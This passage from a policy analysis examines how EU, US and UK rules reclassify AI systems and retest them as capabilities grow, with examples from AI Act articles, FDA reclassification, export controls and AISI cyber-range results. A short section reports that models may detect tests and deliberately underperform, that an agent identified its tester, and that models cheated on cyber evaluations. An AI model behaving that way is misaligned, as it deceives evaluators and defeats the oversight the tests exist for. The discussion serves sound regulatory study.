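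| Change the exemption conditions (Article 6(6) and (7)) | Everyone | Commission | "Concrete and reliable evidence" | Same |
| Change the compute threshold (Article 51(3)) | Everyone | Commission | The figure no longer reflects the state of the art | Same |
| Designate a model (Article 52) | One model | Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | Criteria in Annex XIII | Two weeks to process an alert, no deadline for the decision |
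| Correct a classification (Article 80) | One system | National authority | "Sufficient reason" to doubt the classification, then an evaluation | The authority sets the deadline for compliance |

### Adding a high-risk use

The Commission changes Annex III through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers legislators have given it. It consults national experts, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Under Article 97, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Commission holds this power until August 2029. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

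The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a new area requires legislation. To decide whether a use is risky enough, it must consider eleven criteria, including how widely the systems are used, how easily a human can override them, whether they have already caused harm, and what benefits they bring. Capability and accuracy are not among the criteria. A gain in capability matters only if it affects something the criteria cover, such as how independently the system acts or how many employers use it.

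"Summarising job applications" would meet the condition about areas because employment is a listed area. The Commission would then have to show that summaries are as risky as listed uses such as filtering applications. It could plausibly show this for version 3 but not for version 1, so a sensible entry would cover only summaries that select facts to suit a particular job.

### The first annual review

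Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing. The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May 2026, proposes no change to Annex III.

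The Commission consulted national governments, received 547 responses from the public and other interested parties, and studied 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. About 30% of the incidents deserved closer analysis, and roughly 380 of those probably fell within an Annex III area. Many matched uses already on the list, such as CV scanning. About a fifth of respondents suggested additions or extensions. Many governments thought it was too early for changes because the high-risk duties had not yet begun.

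The Commission decided to keep watching several uses that the list doesn't clearly cover, such as tenant screening, debt collection and chatbots that offer emotional support. It says it needs to see a "demonstrable and comparable risk" before adding a use, and that novelty and public concern are not enough.

That standard protects companies from rules based on a passing scare, but this kind of evidence is a poor way to detect capability drift. The database relies mostly on media reports, and a summariser that quietly shapes shortlists is unlikely to make the news. The Commission also set aside hypothetical incidents. The newest incidents in the review were almost a year old when it came out, so they could not reflect capabilities that tools had gained since.

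The Commission did find a gap in the list of banned practices, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Only legislators can change the list, and they were already negotiating a ban, which they included in the July 2026 amendment. The next annual review is also due in 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

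### Changing the exemption

The Commission can also change the four conditions under which a listed system is not treated as high-risk. It may add or modify a condition if there is good evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if there is good evidence that this is necessary to protect people. No change may reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission does not appear to have used either power, and the conditions don't apply until December 2027.

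The wording makes it awkward to tighten a condition. Suppose the Commission found that vendors of tools like version 3 were misusing the exemption for preparatory tasks. It couldn't use its power to modify the condition, because that requires evidence that systems are harmless. It could delete the condition, but that would also remove the exemption from tools that merely fetch the relevant law for an official. The Commission would probably try to address the misuse through its guidelines, which are much easier to revise but don't bind the courts.

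### Moving the compute threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could make a capability test part of the rule without new legislation.

Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to brief EU governments that September on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By early December 2026 the threshold hadn't changed, and according to LexisNexis, the Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk that year.

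The AI Act sets no deadline for deciding whether to change its compute threshold. The annual review covers Annex III and the banned practices but not the threshold, and the first general evaluation of the Act isn't due until August 2029. Under EU financial law, the Commission adopted new thresholds in July 2026 for clearing, the use of a central intermediary to settle derivatives trades. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026), the same regulation sets out mechanisms that trigger a review of those thresholds. A similar clause in the AI Act could require a review whenever, for instance, the number of models above the compute threshold doubled.

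### Designating a single model

The Commission can place a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An average model with enough business customers could therefore attract the Commission's attention, although reach is only one of the criteria.

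A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to act by issuing an alert, which more than half its members must support under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Once the alert is complete, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has two weeks to decide whether to request information, test the model or take other measures. The Office can ask for more evidence before the two weeks begin. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Office to obtain documents from a developer.

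The Commission had intended to rely on these alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its full powers of investigation, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the appointment of the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, so for most of that year there seems to have been nobody to send alerts.

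The AI Office has since begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold yet. If it did, the provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would need new reasons.

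### Correcting a company's own classification

Article 80 lets a national authority examine a system that its provider has classified as exempt. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance everywhere it sells the system in the EU. The provider can be fined for failing to do so or for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. No authority can have used this power on a high-risk system yet, because the duties it enforces begin in December 2027.

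Strictly speaking, the authority only establishes that the system had already lost the exemption; it doesn't change the system's status. The finding also doesn't bind a competitor with an identical product, so the competitor can wait until it is investigated itself.

Article 80 covers systems whose vendors claim the exemption. If a vendor says its tool was never on the Annex III list, an authority can investigate under Article 79, which covers any AI system that presents a risk, but it can order corrections only if the system breaks the Act's rules. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that follows the rules and is still dangerous, but only if the system is high-risk. None of the three articles therefore seems to let an authority order corrections to a risky tool that is truly outside Annex III, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. The Commission would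 have to change the list to cover such a tool.

### Reclassifying medical devices in the United States

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Most class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest form of review. Class II devices usually need only a 510(k), but they must also meet "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. The FDA can move a type of device to a higher or lower class, on its own initiative or after a manufacturer petitions it. To do so, it needs valid scientific evidence that the new class would reasonably assure safety and effectiveness. It generally publishes a proposal and takes comments before deciding, and for some older types of device it must also consult an expert panel.

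In January 2020 the FDA moved several types of image-analysis software from class III to class II. These programs mark possible breast cancers on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound images, lung nodules on chest X-rays or decay on dental X-rays, so that a clinician looks again. The FDA had approved the first such program for mammograms in 1998 and proposed the change in June 2018. US law lets the agency use data from an approved application to reclassify other devices six years after approval.

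By then the old classification had become rather odd. In 2017 the FDA had used the De Novo route to grant class II status to a program that helped radiologists judge how suspicious a breast lesion was. For more than two years after that, software that only marked a spot faced stricter review than software that helped interpret it.

The FDA moved the software into class II even though Lehman and colleagues (2015) had compared more than 600,000 US mammograms, read with or without such programs, and found that the programs did not improve accuracy. The agency had to decide whether special controls could manage the risks. One of these controls requires manufacturers to test whether the software improves clinicians' performance. This class II category excludes software that recommends a diagnosis or decides which patients a doctor should see first, so a program that gains either function needs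 a different classification.

The FDA can also bring excluded decision-support software back under device law. According to the FDA's 2026 guidance, the exclusion ends under section 520(o)(3) if the government issues a final order finding that the software is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The agency must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must also consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, who uses it and where, and whether a professional has a reasonable chance to check its advice.

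This power could apply to a record summariser that had started to imply diagnoses, even if its vendor still met the four criteria on paper. The FDA does not appear to have used it as of early December 2026. The agency would have trouble gathering the evidence, because vendors whose software isn't a medical device don't have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to it, as device manufacturers do.

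### US export limits on computers

The US government had to keep changing the speed threshold in its export controls on computers. In the 1990s it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Companies needed a licence to sell computers above the threshold to buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The table gives the threshold for civilian buyers in those countries.

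| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed the same for almost four years, then rose about 27-fold over the next two and a half years. Ordinary business computers had become so fast that the old limits would have required licences for routine sales.

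Congress passed a law in 1997 that made the limit slower to revise. It required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, even if the sale needed no licence. The president could raise that figure only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. In between, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to exceed the old limit, and used the export restrictions to advertise its speed. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

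The president's report had to cover whether buyers could get similar computers elsewhere, what military uses the faster machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 2002 that the case for the latest increase in the limit had not fully addressed these questions. Showing that a computer is widely available is much easier than working out what a foreign army could do with it. The limit therefore tended to rise as faster computers became widely available, even though using them to design weapons was no less dangerous than before.

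The auditors had also pointed out in 2000 that buyers could exceed the limit without a licence by linking many slower computers. Raising the limit couldn't fix that. Neither could the new measure of speed that the government substituted for MTOPS in 2006, because it still measured single machines.

### Quick revision and legal certainty

A threshold is already somewhat out of date when it takes effect. Let $g$ again be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If a new threshold takes effect $L$ years after the regulator gathers its evidence, and stays in force for $T$ years, then by the end it is too high by a factor of

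$$g^{L+T}$$

With $g = 3$ and nine months for drafting and objections, a threshold that the Commission revised every year would be almost 7 times too high just before each revision. One that it revised every three years would be about 62 times too high. The Commission could reduce the error by choosing the figure it expected to need halfway through the threshold's time in force, but the threshold would then cover some harmless models at first.

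Frequent changes to the threshold make planning harder for companies, which schedule large training runs many months ahead. If a developer started training a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the Commission lowered the threshold to $5 \times 10^{24}$ before the model was finished, the developer would have to meet duties it hadn't planned for. The Commission could apply a new figure only to models whose training starts later, but older models would then be exempt from it for as long as they stayed on sale. Each revision also invites lobbying, and governments that want to protect their own companies will not always ask for the figure that best matches the risk.

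A reasonable compromise is to revise the general rule on a published schedule and handle exceptions one at a time between revisions. If regulators can designate a surprisingly capable small model within weeks, it matters less that the threshold is a year old. However, designation is less predictable for the developer, which can calculate its training compute but can't predict how the Commission will weigh seven criteria.

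Reclassification also depends on information regulators often lack. To list a new use, the Commission needs evidence of harm from systems whose providers may have no duty to report it. To designate a model, it needs test results from a developer that never had to notify it. The FDA could draw on approved applications when it moved image software to a lighter class, but it has no such files on software outside device law. Regulators therefore know most about products already in the strict category, which makes it easier to relax a rule than to notice that a product now needs a stricter one.

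Anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, and such a complaint would probably be what prompts an investigation of the CV summariser. But a rejected applicant may not know that the recruiter used a summariser, let alone that its vendor had changed the model.

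## Retesting on a schedule or when measured capability rises

An authority could require a tool to be retested at set times or after set events, regardless of its label, instead of waiting for complaints. Developers of the most advanced models already do roughly this under an EU code of practice and their own safety frameworks. Vendors of ordinary products usually have no such duty, even if their products run on those models.

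### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A test every six months | Changes between tests |
| Added compute | A test after a fourfold rise in effective compute | New tools, new instructions, longer reasoning |
| Measured jump | A full test when the score on a short test rises by ten points | Abilities outside the short test |
| Incident | A test after a serious cyberattack | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

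Retesting on a fixed schedule is the easiest rule to enforce. But if a supplier can change the model on any day, a change goes untested for half the interval on average, or three months when tests are six months apart. The model behind DeepSeek's alias would have changed about three times between such tests.

A compute trigger bases retesting on how much training compute the developer uses rather than on fixed dates, and one based on effective compute also counts gains in training efficiency. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that models sometimes improve without a major new training run.

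A measured jump in capability is the retesting trigger closest to what regulators care about, but detecting a jump requires testing. The practical answer is to run a short, cheap test often and a long, expensive one only when the short test's score rises. An incident can trigger retesting without a prior test, but somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to the tool.

### The EU's code of practice

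The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows for all four. It applies only to models with systemic risk, not to the products that other companies build on them. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter alone. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

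Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, the model's users, its tools, or how much compute it can use to answer. The code sets no figures, so one developer could test every month and another after each doubling of compute. Each has to justify its choice in its safety framework.

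The code requires a full assessment before release, and again whenever a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Examples include further training, additional tools, more compute for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident involving a similar model. A better testing method can also be a reason to reassess. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. These triggers cover most of the ways a model can improve without a large new training run.

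A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. The first exception depends on the lighter tests, because a developer that hasn't tested a model can hardly know whether its capabilities have changed. Signatories must review the framework itself every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt it.

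### How Anthropic and OpenAI set their intervals

Anthropic once used numerical triggers for retesting. Its early policy called for comprehensive tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). In October 2024 it switched to testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training, because it had found that the three-month interval made its teams test often instead of thoroughly.

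Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has no compute trigger. The company now publishes a report on the risks of all its public models "every 3-6 months", and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

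The new triggers can catch an improvement that took little compute. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and outsiders would find that judgment harder to dispute than whether a factor of four had been reached. The company has also had trouble defining its capability thresholds. In February it said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out one threshold for automated AI research. It revised its definition of a similar threshold in April and again in July.

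The rewrite also dropped a commitment to keep risks acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says this broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. Both points seem fair, and they show that outsiders can't rely much on a retest schedule the developer is free to rewrite.

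OpenAI explains how it meets the EU code and California's law in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. Its wording is softer than the code's in several places:

| Subject | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month interval | Send an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
| Exception | Capabilities "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
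| Lighter tests | Will run them at trigger points | "May from time to time" run them |

OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, so the full version may be stricter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets capability thresholds, called High and Critical. When preliminary tests of its Astra model could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security controls. It did so without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain result, though it will sometimes restrict a safe model.

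### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring rules rely on what happens once people use a product, which a test beforehand can only imitate.

| Rule | Who reports serious incidents | Usual deadline | Tools left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Exempt and unlisted systems |
| EU code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days | Other models, and other companies' products |
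| US device law | Device manufacturers | 30 days | Software outside device law |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations | 15 days | Smaller models and ordinary products |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Smaller developers and ordinary products |

Beyond incidents, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies. It doesn't require a fixed test or set a date for one. A provider could therefore monitor error rates carefully and still miss a new ability in its tool if no requirement depended on that ability. The duty begins when the other high-risk duties do, and it doesn't apply to a vendor that treats its CV summariser as exempt.

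The EU code gives outsiders a larger role. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. Evaluators can repeat a test even when the developer sees no reason to. But their tests would not cover the hiring tool that a vendor has built on the model.

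In September 2025, the US FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which indicators to track, where the data should come from, and what should trigger a further assessment. The request created no new duty. Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries, but a device can gradually get better or worse without causing an event to report.

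The state laws are even narrower, covering severe events such as a death that results from a developer losing control of a model. If a CV summariser unfairly kept 200 people from getting an interview, the harm would fall far below that threshold. The EU code counts infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents, so discrimination could qualify, but the people affected would see only an ordinary rejection.

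### Retest intervals and the UK's cyber tests

Cyberattack tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute give some idea of how quickly a test result can go out of date. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets when told to break in.

One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. The range's network was small and weakly defended. The model did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

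The institute later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model under the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this checkpoint completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The rise on the first range could easily be chance, since ten attempts are too few to separate a 30% success rate from a 60% one. Completing the second range is better evidence of a real gain.

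On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in every time they finished a run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a real company.

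An authority that tested in April and retested annually would still have believed in December that the best models could beat only weak networks. With a six-month interval, it would have tested again in October. GPT-6 Astra existed by then, since the institute had published another study of it on 28 September, but the test would have revealed the change only if a hard enough range had been ready.

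The institute has also estimated how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an estimate from November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and one from February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. If it doubles every $d$ months, then over an interval of $T$ months it grows by a factor of

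$$G = 2^{T/d}$$

| Time between tests | Growth if it doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

Later models exceeded even the faster trend, so the figures in the last column may be too low. At the faster trend's rate, the length of tasks the strongest models can handle would more than double in the six months between reports under the EU code.

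These figures compare successive models, many of them from different companies. They are weak evidence about a product that stays on one fixed version, and signatories to the EU code must assess each new model before release anyway. The figures matter more to a vendor that always switches to the newest model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks cyber skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvement. A vendor that upgrades to get better prose may therefore also get abilities it never wanted and has no reason to test for.

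### What tests can miss

A model that realises it is being tested might behave differently or deliberately do badly. The EU code lists this as a form of deception and asks developers to guard against it. *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April experiment in which an AI agent in an isolated test environment worked out the name of the AI Security Institute, which was running the test. A model can also score higher than its ability deserves by exploiting a flaw in the test, and the institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A retest can therefore show a jump in ability that didn't happen, or hide one that did. Reading the record of what the model did helps, but it takes longer than reading a score.

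Once the best models pass a test every time, it can't show whether the next model is better. The institute warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Experts spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected it to last for some time, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Results from a new test also can't be compared with earlier results unless the tester runs the old models on it, as the institute did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

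**Tools and compute.** A test measures what a model can do with particular tools and a set amount of compute. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so its real ability was probably higher than its score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers should, under the EU code, match the resources of likely misusers and the model's expected use, for instance by adapting its tools and compute. OpenAI reasonably treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but this makes a pass less useful, because a model that stayed under a threshold in the test might cross it after a customer connects it to a database.

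Running a test once may cost only $50, but few small companies could spend five months building one. The EU code lets smaller developers write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, offers a free template for a safety framework. The UK institute gives away its testing software, including a program that stops a test once the result is precise enough. Shared tests would save more money, but developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would then be less reliable.

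### A small version for the CV summariser

Retesting should be easier for an ordinary product than for a frontier model. A frontier developer has to look for dangerous abilities it may not have thought of, while the CV summariser's vendor mainly needs to know whether the tool has begun to shape shortlists. Minimal retesting would need a version notice, a fixed test set and an override log.

Before each update, the vendor would send employers the version notice, which would list the exact model version and any changes to the model, the system prompt, the connected data or the amount of reasoning. A vendor that requests its model by an alias couldn't promise this, so it would have to either pin a version or also test on a schedule.

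The vendor could build the fixed test set from 100 pairs of old applications, used with the applicants' permission. In each pair, experts who had read both full CVs would have agreed which applicant suited the job better. Reviewers would then see only the two summaries and choose. Guessing would get 50% right. Suppose reviewers choose correctly 60% of the time with version 1 of the summariser, which gives bare dates and degrees, and 85% of the time with version 3. The vendor could commit to repeating its legal assessment whenever the score rose at least 15 points above that of the last version it assessed. If nothing had changed from version 1, a rise that large would happen by chance in fewer than 2 tests in 100.

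This test avoids some of the problems with frontier tests. Old applications sent through the normal product look like any others, so the model has little to tell it that it is being tested. It wouldn't matter much if the test could no longer measure improvement at scores near 100%, because the vendor would have had to reassess the tool long before then. But the vendor should keep the applications private and test the finished product, not just the model. An employer that connects the tool to its own hiring records would have to run the test again itself.

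At one minute per pair, two reviewers would need more than three hours for each test. A vendor that updates every two weeks would spend about 87 hours a year on testing, which is a lot for a company of five people. It could first run a program that counts how many summaries now mention different facts, and use reviewers only when that number is high. It should still use reviewers once or twice a year, because a summary can mention the same facts but contain a much stronger hint about whom to interview.

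The override log is harder to design, since the summariser makes no explicit recommendation to override. The employer could instead record how often recruiters opened the full CV and how often they invited someone after reading only the summary. If recruiters opened 70% of CVs in March and 15% in September, the tool's influence might well have grown, even with no update. As with any override rate, the drop wouldn't prove that influence had grown, because the summaries might have become complete enough for the job. The employer could check by asking a few recruiters to choose from the full CVs.

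The vendor would hold the version notices and test results, and the employer would hold the log, so they would have to share them to have a complete record. The AI Act doesn't expressly require any of this for an exempt tool, so for now an employer that wants it will have to put it in the contract.
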